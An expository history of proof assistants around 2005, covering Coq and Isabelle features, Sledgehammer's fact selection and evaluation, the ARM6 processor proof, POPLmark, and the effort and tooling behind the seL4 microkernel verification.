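The tactic `break_ands` replaces any assumption of the form A ∧ B with the separate assumptions A and B, and splits any goal of that form into two goals. It repeats these steps until neither applies. The script `intro H; break_ands; assumption` proves that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A. When the developers rewrote two of Coq's own logic tactics in the tactic language Ltac, the new versions ran faster and produced shorter proofs.

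Users of both systems could write their scripts in Proof General, an interface for the Emacs editor by David Aspinall and colleagues at Edinburgh. It sends the script to the proof assistant one step at a time, shows the remaining goals, and marks the part the assistant has accepted. The user undoes a step by moving back up the text. Edinburgh LCF had offered only a prompt for typing ML.

### Reusing other people's work

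Addition means something different for whole numbers, real numbers and complex numbers, but many of the same laws hold for all three. Isabelle's type classes, by Nipkow and later Wenzel, let a user prove a theorem once from the laws and then apply it to every type that satisfies them. To put a new type in the class of linear orders, for example, the user defines ≤ for it and proves the order laws. All existing theorems about linear orders then apply to it. Matthieu Sozeau added type classes to Coq only after 2005.

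Type classes also made it harder to keep definitions consistent, and the Isabelle/HOL of 2005 was not quite sound. In 2006 Steven Obua found that Isabelle accepted some overloaded definitions that led to contradictions. Years later, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu found further gaps in the checks meant to prevent circular definitions.

Coq gained Jacek Chrząszcz's module system during the version 7 series of 2001 to 2003. With it, a user can write, for example, a library of lookup tables for any type of key that has an ordering. Another user can then supply a particular type, with proofs about its ordering, and get the tables and all their theorems. Isabelle's locales, introduced in 1999, similarly let a user prove theorems about an arbitrary group and then apply them to a particular one.

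By the end of the 1990s, HOL came with libraries for integers, real numbers, n-bit machine words and group theory, many of them written by users. By 2001, Coq's users had contributed a proof of the fundamental theorem of algebra, a floating-point library and a formal description of a subset of C. In 2004 Gerwin Klein, who later led the seL4 proof, founded the Archive of Formal Proofs with Nipkow and Paulson. The Archive is a refereed collection of Isabelle proofs, and its maintainers keep them working with each new release. Without such maintenance, a proof can stop working after a few years because small changes to the tools or libraries break its script. The Archive was too new in 2005 to explain much about seL4, but its founders evidently thought there was already enough work worth keeping.

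### From proofs to programs that run

Program extraction turns a function written in Coq's logic, itself a kind of program, into an ordinary program. Christine Paulin-Mohring developed the method in the late 1980s. For example, a user can write a sorting function in Coq and prove that its output is in order. Extraction then removes the proof and produces code in a language such as Caml. In 1995 Coq's developers wrote that they were still far from using the method smoothly alongside compilers and other standard tools.

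Coq's 2001 extraction tool, by Jean-Christophe Filliâtre and Pierre Letouzey, could handle every term of Coq's logic, which its predecessor could not, and could also produce Haskell. CompCert relies on extraction to become a runnable compiler. Stefan Berghofer and Nipkow gave Isabelle/HOL a comparable code generator in the early 2000s.

### Two theorems and a processor

The four colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map without giving two neighbouring regions the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of 1977 relied on a computer to check a large number of cases, and some mathematicians doubted the code. Georges Gonthier's Coq proof of 2005 removed that doubt. He wrote the case check as functions inside Coq, where the proof kernel could run them, and proved that the theorem follows if they succeed.

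By 2005, Jeremy Avigad's group had formalised the prime number theorem in Isabelle. According to the theorem, the number of primes up to x is roughly x / ln x, with a relative error that shrinks to zero as x grows. Paulson had told Gordon in 1982 that he hoped to see it formalised one day. Avigad's group used an "elementary" proof that avoids complex analysis, for which Isabelle had little support at the time. Harrison later formalised a proof by complex analysis in HOL Light.

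The ARM6 proof resembles the seL4 and CompCert proofs in that it compares a detailed system with its specification. In the 1980s people had verified simple academic processors, such as a toy design of Gordon's, and later they verified parts of commercial ones. Gordon's group in Cambridge and Graham Birtwistle's in Leeds wanted to verify a complete commercial processor. Their first grant application failed because the ARM6 was obsolete. They applied again with a letter in which ARM explained that its current designs were too sensitive to share, and the project began in 2000.

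Two students in Leeds, Dominic Pajak and Daniel Schostak, wrote and tested models of the instruction set and of the hardware. Anthony Fox in Cambridge translated the models into HOL4 and proved that they agree. In simplified form, let i be the state of the hardware when an instruction is about to start, and run(i) its state after the clock cycles that the instruction takes. The function abs turns a hardware state into what a programmer sees, and step gives the effect of one instruction according to the instruction set. The theorem is

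abs(run(i)) = step(abs(i)) for every such state i.

The function abs hides internal registers and also adjusts the program counter. The ARM6 fetches instructions ahead of time, so its program counter is eight bytes past the instruction it is executing, and abs subtracts eight. Fox proved the theorem by symbolic simulation, which means running each instruction on variables instead of numbers. If two registers hold x and y, then after an addition a third holds x + y, whatever x and y are.

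One awkward case was a program that overwrites an instruction the processor has already fetched. The real ARM6 still executes the old instruction. The team tried forbidding such programs, then "repairing" the processor in the model, but neither matched the actual chip, so they changed the specification to describe what the chip does.

In *Formal Specification and Verification of ARM6*, Gordon reports that the ARM6 verification took two person-years and was, as far as the team knew, the first to cover all the instructions of an off-the-shelf commercial processor. The proof itself took Fox about a year, according to Gordon's *The unforeseen evolution of an ARM verification project* (2015). Much of the remaining work went into adapting a pencil-and-paper method to HOL4 and writing supporting tools, which improved HOL4's handling of machine words and symbolic execution. So even around 2000, the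 team had to extend the tools before they could handle a processor of this size, but one experienced person could do most of that work.

Better hardware helped make all these proofs possible. Paulson developed Cambridge LCF on his department's shared computer, which had 4 MB of memory. By the mid-1990s, some researchers had machines with 64 MB.

### What outsiders thought in 2005

Most of these achievements belong to people who built the tools or worked beside those who did. The organisers of the 2005 POPLmark challenge were outsiders, programming-language researchers who wanted to know whether people like them could use proof assistants routinely. In *It is Time to Mechanize Programming Language Metatheory?*, Pierce, Sewell and colleagues describe spending six months trying the tools as experts on languages but relative novices at machine-checked proof. They counted Coq, HOL and Isabelle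 among "several mature tools", and concluded that the technology had developed "almost to the point" where language researchers could use it widely. They reached this judgement before anyone knew how CompCert or seL4 would turn out, unlike the award citation of 2016.

*Mechanized Metatheory for the Masses* described its goal as a world in which every paper on programming languages comes with machine-checked proofs. Its challenge problems concerned a small language with functions, records and subtyping, which lets a program use a value of one type where it expects a more general one. Entrants had to prove, among other things, that a program that passes the type checker never reaches a meaningless step, and to show that their definitions could run example programs.

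Entrants submitted fifteen solutions using seven tools. The University of Pennsylvania's list of entrants includes Leroy, Adam Chlipala and Jérôme Vouillon, who used Coq, and Berghofer, who used Isabelle/HOL. Many entrants never completed the parts on records or running programs because they spent so much of their effort on variable binding.

Variable binding is harder to handle in a machine-checked proof than on paper. The function "given x, return x + y" doesn't change if x is renamed to z. But replacing y with x by simple text substitution gives "given x, return x + x", which is wrong because the new x was supposed to refer to something outside the function. People writing proofs on paper avoid this by promising to choose fresh names, whereas a machine-checked proof has to spell out the renaming. One remedy is to replace each bound variable with the number of enclosing functions between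 it and the one that introduced it. This removes the clashes, but the numbers then need adjusting whenever an expression moves. The fifteen solutions used seven different techniques for binding.

Three years later, Charguéraud, Pierce and colleagues still called constructing such proofs "a black art". *POPLMark Reloaded*, a 2019 successor to the challenge, cites a project in which about 400 of some 550 lemmas were tedious groundwork for handling variables. *The Next 700 Challenge Problems for Reasoning with Higher-Order Abstract Syntax Representations* (2015) credits POPLmark with doing much to spread proof assistants among programming-language researchers, but the goal of a machine-checked appendix for every paper was still far from being met. In 2014, about 10% of submissions to POPL, a leading conference in the field, had complete machine-checked proofs.

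The seL4 and CompCert teams could mostly avoid this difficulty. A C variable is a place in memory, and running a C program changes what is stored there without substituting anything into the program's text. Names can still cause trouble, as in the CompCert bug with two variables of the same name, but the teams did not need hundreds of lemmas about renaming. In this one respect, POPLmark was therefore a harder test of the proof assistants than verifying a C compiler or a microkernel written in C.

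## How does proof automation such as Sledgehammer work, and did the two projects depend on it?

Sledgehammer, Isabelle's best-known tool for proving tedious lemmas automatically, sends a goal to several outside provers at once. Neither seL4 nor CompCert could have needed such a tool to get started, because Sledgehammer first appeared in February 2007, about three years into the seL4 project, and the closest counterpart for Coq, CompCert's proof assistant, dates from 2018. Both teams relied on simpler automation, mostly of kinds available by 1995, and did a great deal by hand.

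### Rewriting, search and arithmetic

The simplest kind of automation is the simplifier, which replaces terms with equal but simpler ones, using equations from the library. Many equations hold only under a condition. In Isabelle/HOL, `drop n xs` is the list xs without its first n elements, and one rule about it is

if length xs ≤ n, then drop n xs = [].

To apply this rule to `drop 5 [a, b, c]`, the simplifier must first prove that length [a, b, c] ≤ 5. It calls itself on this condition, rewrites the length to 3 and then 3 ≤ 5 to "true", and then replaces the original term with the empty list. According to Paulson and colleagues, Edinburgh LCF could do this by the end of the 1970s.

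A simplifier doesn't try one approach and then go back to try another. Isabelle's classical reasoner does. Users tag theorems as rules that it may apply backwards from the goal or forwards from the assumptions. The rules for set intersection are:

- Backwards: to prove x ∈ A ∩ B, prove x ∈ A and x ∈ B.
- Forwards: from x ∈ A ∩ B, conclude x ∈ A and x ∈ B.

To prove that A ∩ B is a subset of B ∩ A, the reasoner takes an arbitrary x in A ∩ B and tries to show that x is in B ∩ A. The forward rule gives x ∈ A and x ∈ B, and the backward rule splits the goal into those same two facts. Because each rule deals with a single symbol, hundreds can be active without making the search unmanageable. The procedure `auto` combines this search with the simplifier. Paulson (2022), in *Sledgehammer*, recalls that in 1988 Isabelle could automatically prove a fact about intersections of families of sets.

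Decision procedures settle every question of a particular kind. Linear arithmetic, for example, covers addition, comparison and multiplication by constants, but not the product of two variables. The repaired midpoint function needs a fact of this kind, that if low ≤ high, then low + q ≤ high, where q is half of high − low, rounded down. The procedure can prove this from 2q ≤ high − low. If low + q were greater than high, q would be greater than high − low, and 2q would be greater still, which is a contradiction. Linear arithmetic procedures were widely available by about 1995. Paulson and Blanchette write in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer, a Practical Link* that obvious identities can take hours to prove without such procedures.

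The simplifier and the classical reasoner use only the rules that somebody has tagged or that the user names. If a proof needs another lemma from the library, the user has to know about it.

### Sledgehammer on a small goal

By the early 2000s, automatic theorem provers such as Vampire and SPASS were far better at searching for proofs than anything built into Isabelle. They worked in first-order logic, which is simpler than Isabelle's logic because its variables can't range over functions. People had connected such provers to proof assistants before, but users had to collect the relevant facts and translate the problem themselves, which could take hours.

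In his 2003 grant proposal, Paulson proposed doing all this in the background. He noted that users in the 1980s had shared one computer, so a proof command could use only a few seconds of processor time, whereas 2 GHz processors were now common. Faster hardware, as well as better software, therefore helped make Sledgehammer possible.

Paulson and Blanchette illustrate Sledgehammer with the goal `length (tl xs) ≤ length xs`. The function `tl` removes the first element of a list and leaves an empty list unchanged.

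Sledgehammer first selects a few hundred facts from the library, which contained about 10,000 theorems at the time. Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues (2016), in *Hammering towards QED*, explain how the original filter does this. It starts with the symbols in the goal, which are `length`, `tl` and ≤, and gives every fact a score of roughly

r / (r + i),

where r is the number of relevant symbols in the fact and i is the number of other symbols. Take these two lemmas:

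```
drop_eq_Nil:  (drop n xs = []) = (length xs ≤ n)
drop_tl:      drop n (tl xs) = tl (drop n xs)
```

If we ignore the equals signs, the first lemma has two relevant symbols (`length` and ≤) and two others (`drop` and `[]`), so it scores 1/2. The second has one of each and also scores 1/2. If the filter selects the first lemma, `drop` becomes a relevant symbol, and the second lemma scores 1 in the next round. Unusual symbols count for more than common ones. Newer filters also learn from earlier proofs to favour facts that helped prove similar goals.

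Sledgehammer then translates the selected facts and the negated goal into first-order logic. The original translation left out most type information because including it slowed the provers down too much. This made the translation unsound. For example, Isabelle has a type with only one member. Without types, the theorem that any two members of this type are equal would become a claim that any two things are equal. Josef Urban once tried Sledgehammer's test problems on a prover that learns from its own successes. The prover solved all of them easily because it had found a contradiction in the translated library and kept reusing it. Sledgehammer mostly avoided this problem because its filter usually selected too few facts to contradict each other. Its developers have since found translations that are both sound and efficient.

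Several provers then try to derive a contradiction from the translated problem, all at the same time. Vampire succeeds on the example. Turned round into a direct proof, its argument is:

1. Appending the empty list to xs gives xs, so dropping the first `length xs` elements of xs leaves the empty list.
2. The tail of the empty list is empty, so `tl (drop (length xs) xs) = []`.
3. By `drop_tl`, `drop (length xs) (tl xs) = []`.
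4. By `drop_eq_Nil`, `length (tl xs) ≤ length xs`.

Isabelle can't accept Vampire's proof directly, because every theorem has to come from Isabelle's own proof kernel. The developers first tried to replay the outside provers' proofs step by step, but those proofs left out too much detail. They then tried throwing the proof away and keeping only the list of facts it used. Metis, a weaker prover that Joe Hurd had written for HOL4, searches for a new proof from those facts alone, and its steps go through the proof kernel. The user gets one line to paste into the proof script, a call to `metis` with the names of five facts, including `drop_eq_Nil` and `drop_tl`.

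So Sledgehammer uses Vampire only to pick five facts out of 10,000. Paulson heard that Christoph Weidenbach, who developed SPASS, was shocked to learn that Sledgehammer used the provers in this way. Because of this, a bug in Vampire or an unsound translation can at worst waste the user's time, and anyone can recheck the finished script on a laptop without running the outside provers again.

### How much can it prove?

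*Sledgehammer: Judgement Day* (Böhme and Nipkow, 2010) reports the first large evaluation of the tool, on all 1,240 goals from seven Isabelle developments written without it. Their subjects included a security protocol and a subset of Java. With three provers running for two minutes each, and Metis given up to 30 seconds to rebuild each proof, Sledgehammer proved 48% of the goals. The rate ranged from 18% for the development on the fast Fourier transform to 63% for the one on the fundamental theorem of algebra. Running the three provers together for five seconds worked as well as running the best one alone for two minutes. Metis failed to rebuild around 10% of the proofs that the provers found, usually because it ran out of time.

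*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) seems too generous in calling these results astounding and suggesting that proving the same goals by hand might take years. Böhme and Nipkow counted 53% of the goals as trivial for an Isabelle user, because a single call to a standard tool such as `auto` could prove them. Sledgehammer did better on these than on the rest, and they estimated that it proved only about 34% of the non-trivial goals. When Paulson and Blanchette repeated the test with a newer version and a fourth prover, the figures rose to 52% overall and 38% for the non-trivial goals.

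Sledgehammer has since gained other kinds of provers, including SMT solvers, which combine logical reasoning with procedures for specific domains such as arithmetic. *Seventeen Provers Under the Hammer* (Desharnais, Vukmirović and colleagues, 2022) repeated the 2010 study with 17 provers instead of three.

The most recent evaluation, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested Sledgehammer on about 2,800 theorems from seL4, as a baseline for a system that adds a language model. Sledgehammer proved 40.3% of them, compared with 5.9% for standard tools such as `simp` and `auto` on their own and 77.6% for the new system. However, the theorems that Sledgehammer proved account for only 15.0% of the lines of proof script. The seL4 team's proofs of these theorems averaged 2.3 lines, calculated from the paper's figures, compared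 with nearly 9 lines for the theorems on which Sledgehammer failed.

These rates are hard to convert into hours saved. Ringer and colleagues warn that they don't reflect work on a developing project, where people keep reformulating their goals. The seL4 test was easier than real work because somebody had already stated each theorem correctly and proved the lemmas leading up to it. But it was also harder, because Sledgehammer had to prove each theorem in one go, whereas Paulson advises users to apply `auto` first and then try Sledgehammer on the remaining subgoals. The saving in practice could therefore be well above or below 15%.

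### Counterexample finders and CoqHammer

When Sledgehammer fails, the user doesn't learn whether the goal is difficult or simply false. Isabelle has separate tools for detecting false goals. Suppose a user types this lemma, where `rev` reverses a list and `@` joins two lists:

```
lemma "rev (xs @ ys) = rev xs @ rev ys"
```

Quickcheck tries small or random values, and reports that the lemma fails when xs is [a] and ys is [b]. The left side is then [b, a] and the right side is [a, b], because the user put the last two lists in the wrong order. Quickcheck works less well if the lemma has a condition that random values rarely satisfy, such as that a long list is sorted. Nitpick, which replaced an earlier tool called Refute, turns the search for a counterexample into a finite problem for a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. Nitpick is better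 suited to statements about sets and logic.

Paulson lists Quickcheck and Refute among the tools that Isabelle had by 2005, so they were available for most of the seL4 project. He and his colleagues report that, in a search for a proof about adding signed machine words, Quickcheck and Nitpick found counterexamples to 52.3% of the intermediate goals left after removing duplicates. This gives some idea of how much work such tools can save on goals of this kind.

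Coq's counterpart to Sledgehammer is CoqHammer, which Łukasz Czajka and Cezary Kaliszyk described in 2018. It also selects facts and sends them to outside provers, but it rebuilds the proofs with its own Coq tactics instead of Metis. Coq is harder to connect to these provers because its types can depend on values, as in "lists of length n", and first-order logic has no direct equivalent. The provers also use proof by contradiction, which Coq's logic does not allow in general unless the user adds an axiom.

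CoqHammer proved 44.5% of the theorems in Coq's standard library. Sledgehammer scored 48% in 2010, but on different theorems, so the two figures are weak evidence of which tool is better. Paulson wrote in 2022 that groups with far more money still did not seem to have matched what his Cambridge team had built with a single £250,000 grant. He blamed Coq's kind of type theory, which he said made automation much harder.

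### What the two teams used

Paulson and colleagues call automation "the key to usability" and report that users now see Sledgehammer as indispensable. The seL4 project began around 2004, but the first Sledgehammer was not available until February 2007, and then only in overnight test builds of Isabelle. It became part of an official release that November, less than two years before the seL4 team reported its proof. Paulson describes this version as a prototype and "a mess", which regularly returned proofs that Isabelle could not run. The team might have used it towards the end, but the decision to start the project can't have depended on it.

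*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the team's method as "almost exclusively interactive" proof, which fits this. That doesn't rule out Sledgehammer, because people use it during interactive proof, and the only trace it usually leaves in the script is a call to `metis`. The scripts are better evidence. He and colleagues reproduce one, for a theorem about swapping two access rights, and say that similar patterns recur throughout the project. The script doesn't call `metis`. It unfolds a definition with the simplifier, then alternates between the simplifier and `wp`, a tactic for reasoning about programs, until nothing is left to prove.

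Outside provers contributed to seL4 later. In 2013 the team published an automatic check of the compiler's output against the C code. The check passes many of its goals to SMT solvers such as Z3. The team accepted the solvers' answers without rebuilding the proofs in Isabelle, and Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the result is therefore not strictly a theorem of Isabelle/HOL.

There is also some evidence that Sledgehammer makes proofs easier to maintain. *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, by Bourke, Daum and colleagues, draws on work on seL4 and on Verisoft, another large Isabelle project. It reports that moving a lemma to a different file could break its proof, because `auto` and similar tools depend on which rules are active at that point. A proof from Sledgehammer names the facts it uses, so it depends less on its location. The paper suggests that every proof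 search tool could produce proofs of this kind. By then the seL4 proofs and specifications had grown to about 390,000 lines and maintenance was becoming the main activity, so this was a real advantage, though for preserving existing proofs rather than finding new ones.

CompCert's proof could not have used CoqHammer, which appeared about nine years later. Leroy writes that Coq had procedures for reasoning about equations and for Presburger arithmetic, which is linear arithmetic on whole numbers. But most of the proof consisted of tactics that the user entered one after another. Leroy lists more proof automation first among the things that could have reduced the effort significantly.

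Automation therefore explains less than its reputation suggests. The teams had better simplifiers than were available in 1985, and they had arithmetic procedures that Cambridge LCF could not have offered, since it lacked even negative numbers. This partly supports the claim about mature tools. But these improvements were largely in place by 1995, so they don't explain why nobody verified a kernel like seL4 or a compiler like CompCert in the late 1990s.

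## What did the seL4 proof take from Isabelle/HOL, and what did its team have to build?

Tuch and colleagues argued in 2005 that maturing proof assistants and small kernels had made full verification feasible. They estimated that verifying a whole microkernel would take about 20 person-years, including tool development. Their estimate was roughly right, and tool development took nearly half of the total effort.

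The estimate came from a pilot project on L4, an existing microkernel. The team chose L4's most complex subsystem, which made up about 5% of the source code and lets programs share pages of memory and later take them back. They described part of its behavior in Isabelle/HOL and refined the description into a program in a C-like language. The work took about 1.5 person-years and 14,000 lines of specifications and proofs. Scaling up by code size would give 30 person-years for all of L4, but the pilot included exploring alternatives and proving a general refinement method correct, which nobody would have to do again.

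The team chose Isabelle for practical reasons. It had good documentation, could handle large projects, and was open source, so the team could extend it and work with its developers to fix problems. Harvey Tuch, then a junior PhD student with a background in operating systems, learned enough within two months to do useful proofs. This evidence of Isabelle's maturity dates from before anyone knew whether the seL4 proof would succeed.

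### Designing seL4 in Haskell

The team then verified a new microkernel, seL4, which they designed alongside its proof, so operating-system developers and proof writers had to work together. Operating-system developers tend to start from the hardware and change the design whenever that makes it faster, while proof writers tend to start from a simple model and worry about speed later. *Towards a Practical, Verified Kernel*, by Elphinstone, Klein and colleagues, describes how the team compromised by writing a prototype in Haskell, a programming language whose functions behave much like mathematical ones.

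The developers linked the Haskell prototype to a simulated processor and ran ordinary compiled programs on it before seL4 ran on real hardware. When they found that software running on the prototype needed an extra operation, they added it within hours. A translator turned the same Haskell code into Isabelle/HOL definitions.

The team found a design fault just by doing the translation. Isabelle/HOL required termination proofs even for operations that were supposed to take constant time, and while writing them, the team found a rare case in which sending a message could take unlimited time.

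They then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, because Haskell programs need supporting code that is much bigger than seL4 itself and reclaims memory in a way that doesn't suit real-time systems. The first C version took three weeks. According to the 2009 paper by Klein and colleagues, designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, including the Haskell prototype. A standard estimating tool gives 4 person-years for a program of this kind, and another team had spent about 6 on a comparable microkernel. Writing the prototype in Haskell first therefore doesn't seem to have added any work, and may have saved time.

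The people writing the proof could also ask for changes to the design. Proving the Haskell design correct led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half to fix bugs and the rest to make the proof easier. Klein and colleagues call this freedom "essential to complete the verification in the available time". The team also kept to a subset of C without `goto`, calls through function pointers, or pointers to local variables. This supports one of the rival explanations, that the proof succeeded partly because the team wrote the software to suit it, a freedom that better tools alone would not have given them with somebody else's code.

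### One step of the refinement proof

The proof relates three descriptions of seL4, all of them inside Isabelle/HOL:

- The abstract specification describes what each operation does.
- The executable specification, translated from Haskell, describes how it does it, with explicit data structures and algorithms.
- The C code, which a parser translates into Isabelle/HOL, also fixes how everything is laid out in memory.

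The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one (the "design proof" below) and that the C code refines the executable specification (the "C proof"). It follows that the C code refines the abstract specification.

Both proofs work by simulation, which means matching each step of the more detailed description with a step of the more abstract one. Let σ be a state in the abstract specification and s a state in the executable specification. A relation R(σ, s) defines when the two describe the same situation. The team had to show that

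if R(σ, s) holds and s can go to s′, then σ can go to some σ′ such that R(σ′, s′) holds.

For example, the scheduler decides which thread the processor runs next. A thread is a sequence of instructions from a program. Suppose thread X is waiting for a message, threads Y and Z are ready to run, and Y has higher priority than Z.

| | Abstract specification | Executable specification |
|---|---|---|
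| Before | X waiting; Y and Z ready | X waiting; Y and Z ready; high-priority queue [Y], low-priority queue [Z] |
| Step | choose any ready thread, or the idle thread | search the queues from the highest priority down |
| After | Y, Z or the idle thread is running | Y is running |

Let R mean that both states have the same threads in the same condition, ignoring the queues. R holds before the step. Afterwards, Y is running in the executable specification and in one of the three outcomes the abstract specification allows, so R holds again for that outcome.

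The real proof has to cover every possible state. The search switches to a thread only after checking that it is ready, so the abstract specification always allows its choice. If the search finds no ready thread, it chooses the idle thread, which the specification also allows. Since every step has a match, so does every sequence of steps. The ARM6 theorem, abs(run(i)) = step(abs(i)), is a simpler case in which each detailed state has exactly one abstract counterpart and the specification allows only one next state.

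This part of the abstract specification also allows a scheduler that always chooses the idle thread. The 2009 theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a ready thread will ever run, just as Leroy's theorem doesn't guarantee that CompCert accepts any useful program. The team later removed such open choices from the specification to prove that seL4 can keep one program's data secret from another. An implementation could otherwise leak a secret by letting the secret determine one of those choices. Removing them and updating the existing proofs took 18.5 person-months.

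### Why invariants took most of the effort

The scheduler argument assumes that every entry in a queue refers to a thread. If some other operation deleted Y and reused its memory without removing Y from the queue, the scheduler would read whatever was now in that memory as if it described a thread.

The proof therefore needs an invariant, a property that holds before and after every operation. Here the invariant is that every queue entry points to a thread. The team had to prove that every operation in seL4 preserves it, including those unrelated to scheduling. They proved more than 150 invariants in total. Invariants took about 80% of the effort in the design proof, or more than 6 of its 8 person-years, and matching the steps took the rest.

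Deleting objects was the main reason for many of these invariants. In seL4 a program can use an object only if it holds a capability for it, which is a token that the microkernel keeps and the program cannot forge. The microkernel records in a tree which capabilities derive from which others. Before it reuses a block of memory, it must be sure that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching the whole memory would be slow, so it only checks whether the block's capability has any children in the tree. Klein and colleagues give a simplified version of the argument that this is enough:

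1. Suppose the block's capability has no children, but some object in the block still contains references to other objects.
2. By one invariant, a capability for that object must exist somewhere.
3. By another, any capability for an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability.
4. The block's capability therefore has a child after all, which is a contradiction. So no object in the block contains any references.
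5. By a third invariant, if x refers to y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x. Since the objects in the block contain no references, nothing refers to them either.

seL4 makes one quick comparison at run time. To prove that this comparison is sufficient, the team had to establish facts about every object in memory and show that those facts remain true after every operation.

The C proof took less than 3 person-years because the team could reuse these invariants and did not have to prove any directly about the C code. The proof uncovered many bugs but no algorithmic flaws, because the team had already dealt with those in the design proof.

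### Twenty person-years or twenty-five?

The 2009 paper and its longer 2014 successor, also by Klein and colleagues, break the work down as follows:

| Part | Lines in Isabelle/HOL | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 13,000, generated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | 3 person-months, to set up the translator |
| Design proof | 110,000 | 8 person-years |
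| C proof | 55,000 | just under 3 person-years |
| Frameworks, tools and libraries | not given separately | 9 person-years |

The proof work took about 20 person-years, including 11 on the proof of seL4 itself. The proof scripts, including frameworks and libraries, had 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Trustworthy Systems estimates they would fill 3,500 printed pages.

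Other papers by the team give a total of 25 person-years. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that this figure covers every part of the project, including exploratory work and models that the team later didn't use. About 12 of the 25 were for verifying seL4 itself, which is close to the 11 in the other count. The 2005 forecast was therefore either about right or a fifth too low, depending on which work one includes.

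In 2009 the team expected that verifying a similar microkernel by the same methods would take 6 person-years. Klein later estimated 8 to 10 for the same team and a similar amount of code. Nobody had tested either estimate by verifying a second kernel, but both imply that well over half of the original effort went into reusable work or learning how to do the verification. Isabelle/HOL was therefore mature enough in 2005 for an expert team to start from, but far from a finished tool for verifying C programs.

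The cost was still low by the standards of security certification. The 2014 paper puts it at $362 per line of code, including seL4's development. The industry's rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level of a common certification scheme, is $1,000 per line, and EAL6 doesn't require a proof about the code. The 2009 paper gave this figure as $10,000, which the team later called an embarrassing typo. Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, since certification involves more than verification.

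### What the team added to Isabelle

Much of the additional work was for reasoning about C. The team built a C parser, a precise and partly new theory of memory, and a framework for refinement proofs. Operating-system kernels often pack several values into one machine word, and the team did not trust GCC to compile C's bitfields, which serve this purpose, predictably. They therefore wrote a tool that takes a short description of the layout and generates the C code, an Isabelle/HOL specification of it, and a proof that the two agree.

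According to Bourke and colleagues, the team also wrote between 10 and 20 smaller automated tactics. One of these states and proves simple facts about whole sets of functions, such as that none of them changes a thread's priority. This helps because the proof has many invariants, and the team must prove that each function preserves them, even though most functions have no effect on most invariants.

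Because of the LCF design, the team did not have to trust the generated proofs or the new tactics. Bourke and colleagues report the same benefit for Verisoft.

### Working on a proof that nobody fully understands

By 2012 the seL4 proofs contained about 22,000 lemmas stated by people, or 95,000 including those generated by tools, in roughly 500 files. No one person could understand every detail at once. People joined and left, up to six worked on the same part, and they often proved something a colleague had already proved.

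At the start of the project the team therefore wrote a search command, `find_theorems`. A user can search, for example, for every theorem that contains `length (tl _)`, where the underscore stands for anything. A related tool warns users when they state a lemma that already exists. Both became part of Isabelle. `find_theorems` could search only the files a user had loaded, so the team also built a web page for searching the most recent overnight build of the whole project.

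Checking all the proofs took eight hours. Somebody who improved an early definition might wait for hours before getting back to the lemma that had prompted the change. To shorten the wait, the team wrote a proof cache, which records the definitions and theorems that each theorem depends on. If none of them has changed, the theorem must still be provable, and Isabelle can skip its proof for the time being. The cache doesn't show whether the old proof script still works. Even with the cache, Isabelle could take tens of minutes to read through the definitions and statements.

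The delays also discouraged people from putting lemmas where others would find them. Somebody who proved a general fact about lists in the middle of a file about page tables would often leave it there with a comment such as "FIXME: move". The team wrote a tool called Levity to move these marked lemmas overnight. For each one, Levity identified the other lemmas its proof used, chose the earliest file where they were all available, and replayed the proof there. If the proof worked, Levity moved the lemma.

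The team ran Levity several times near the end of the project but never made it a permanent part of their process. Some lemmas could not be moved because they depended on others that nobody had marked for moving, and checking the result took a second full build. The team had to rewrite Levity to release it for a newer version of Isabelle, because some of the internal functions it relied on no longer existed.

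Both projects had extra work because other people were still developing Isabelle. The seL4 team moved to a new version about once a year and repaired whatever broke, whereas Verisoft stayed with the 2005 version and copied over the features it needed. Isabelle also lacked conveniences that programmers take for granted, such as a command to rename a lemma everywhere. Both projects mixed Isar, one of Isabelle's best-known features, with older-style tactic scripts, and Bourke and colleagues saw no clear benefit from either style.

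Of the tools the team had to build, the C parser and the refinement framework are stronger evidence about Isabelle's maturity than the rest, because without something like them the team could not have proved any theorem about the C code. The cache and the search command mostly saved time, and Levity came too late and worked too rarely to explain the project's success.

### From C to machine code

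The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. An obvious remedy was to compile seL4 with CompCert, a verified compiler, and the team tried this. It needed only minor changes to the code, but the compiled kernel crashed at first because the team's instructions to the linker, the program that joins compiled files together, relied on details of GCC that the C standard doesn't guarantee.

The team fixed this easily, but a deeper problem remained because seL4 deliberately breaks the C standard in some places, for example by treating an integer as a memory address. The team understood CompCert's theorem to cover only programs that follow the standard strictly, so it would not apply to seL4. Also, CompCert defines C in Coq and the seL4 proof defines it in Isabelle/HOL, and nobody had proved that the two definitions agree.

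The team instead developed its 2013 check of GCC's output, which has four stages:

1. HOL4 reads the compiled program as a string of numbers. A model of the ARM processor defines what the numbers mean.
2. A tool by Magnus Myreen converts the machine code of each function into a function in higher-order logic, and proves in HOL4 that the conversion is right.
3. The team's software imports the result into Isabelle/HOL, whose logic is very close to HOL4's. It then translates both this version and the C version into a simple common language.
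4. Two automatic solvers, Z3 and Sonolar, try to prove that each compiled function does only what its C version allows.

If the C code divides an unsigned 32-bit number x by 2 and the compiled code shifts the bits of x one place to the right, a solver can prove that the results are equal for all 2³² values of x without trying each one. Loops are harder because they can repeat any number of times, so the tool looks for points where it can compare the two versions and shows by induction that they agree each time execution reaches those points. Where seL4 breaks the C standard, the tool can use invariants from the earlier proof to justify what the compiled code does.

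This took about 2 person-years, a tenth of the effort of the original proof. Much of what it needed already existed. The ARM model grew out of Anthony Fox's work on the ARM6, and its developers had tested it extensively against real processors. The solvers also came from outside the team. Sharing a logic with HOL4 was therefore an advantage of Isabelle/HOL, but it became useful to seL4 only after the main proof.

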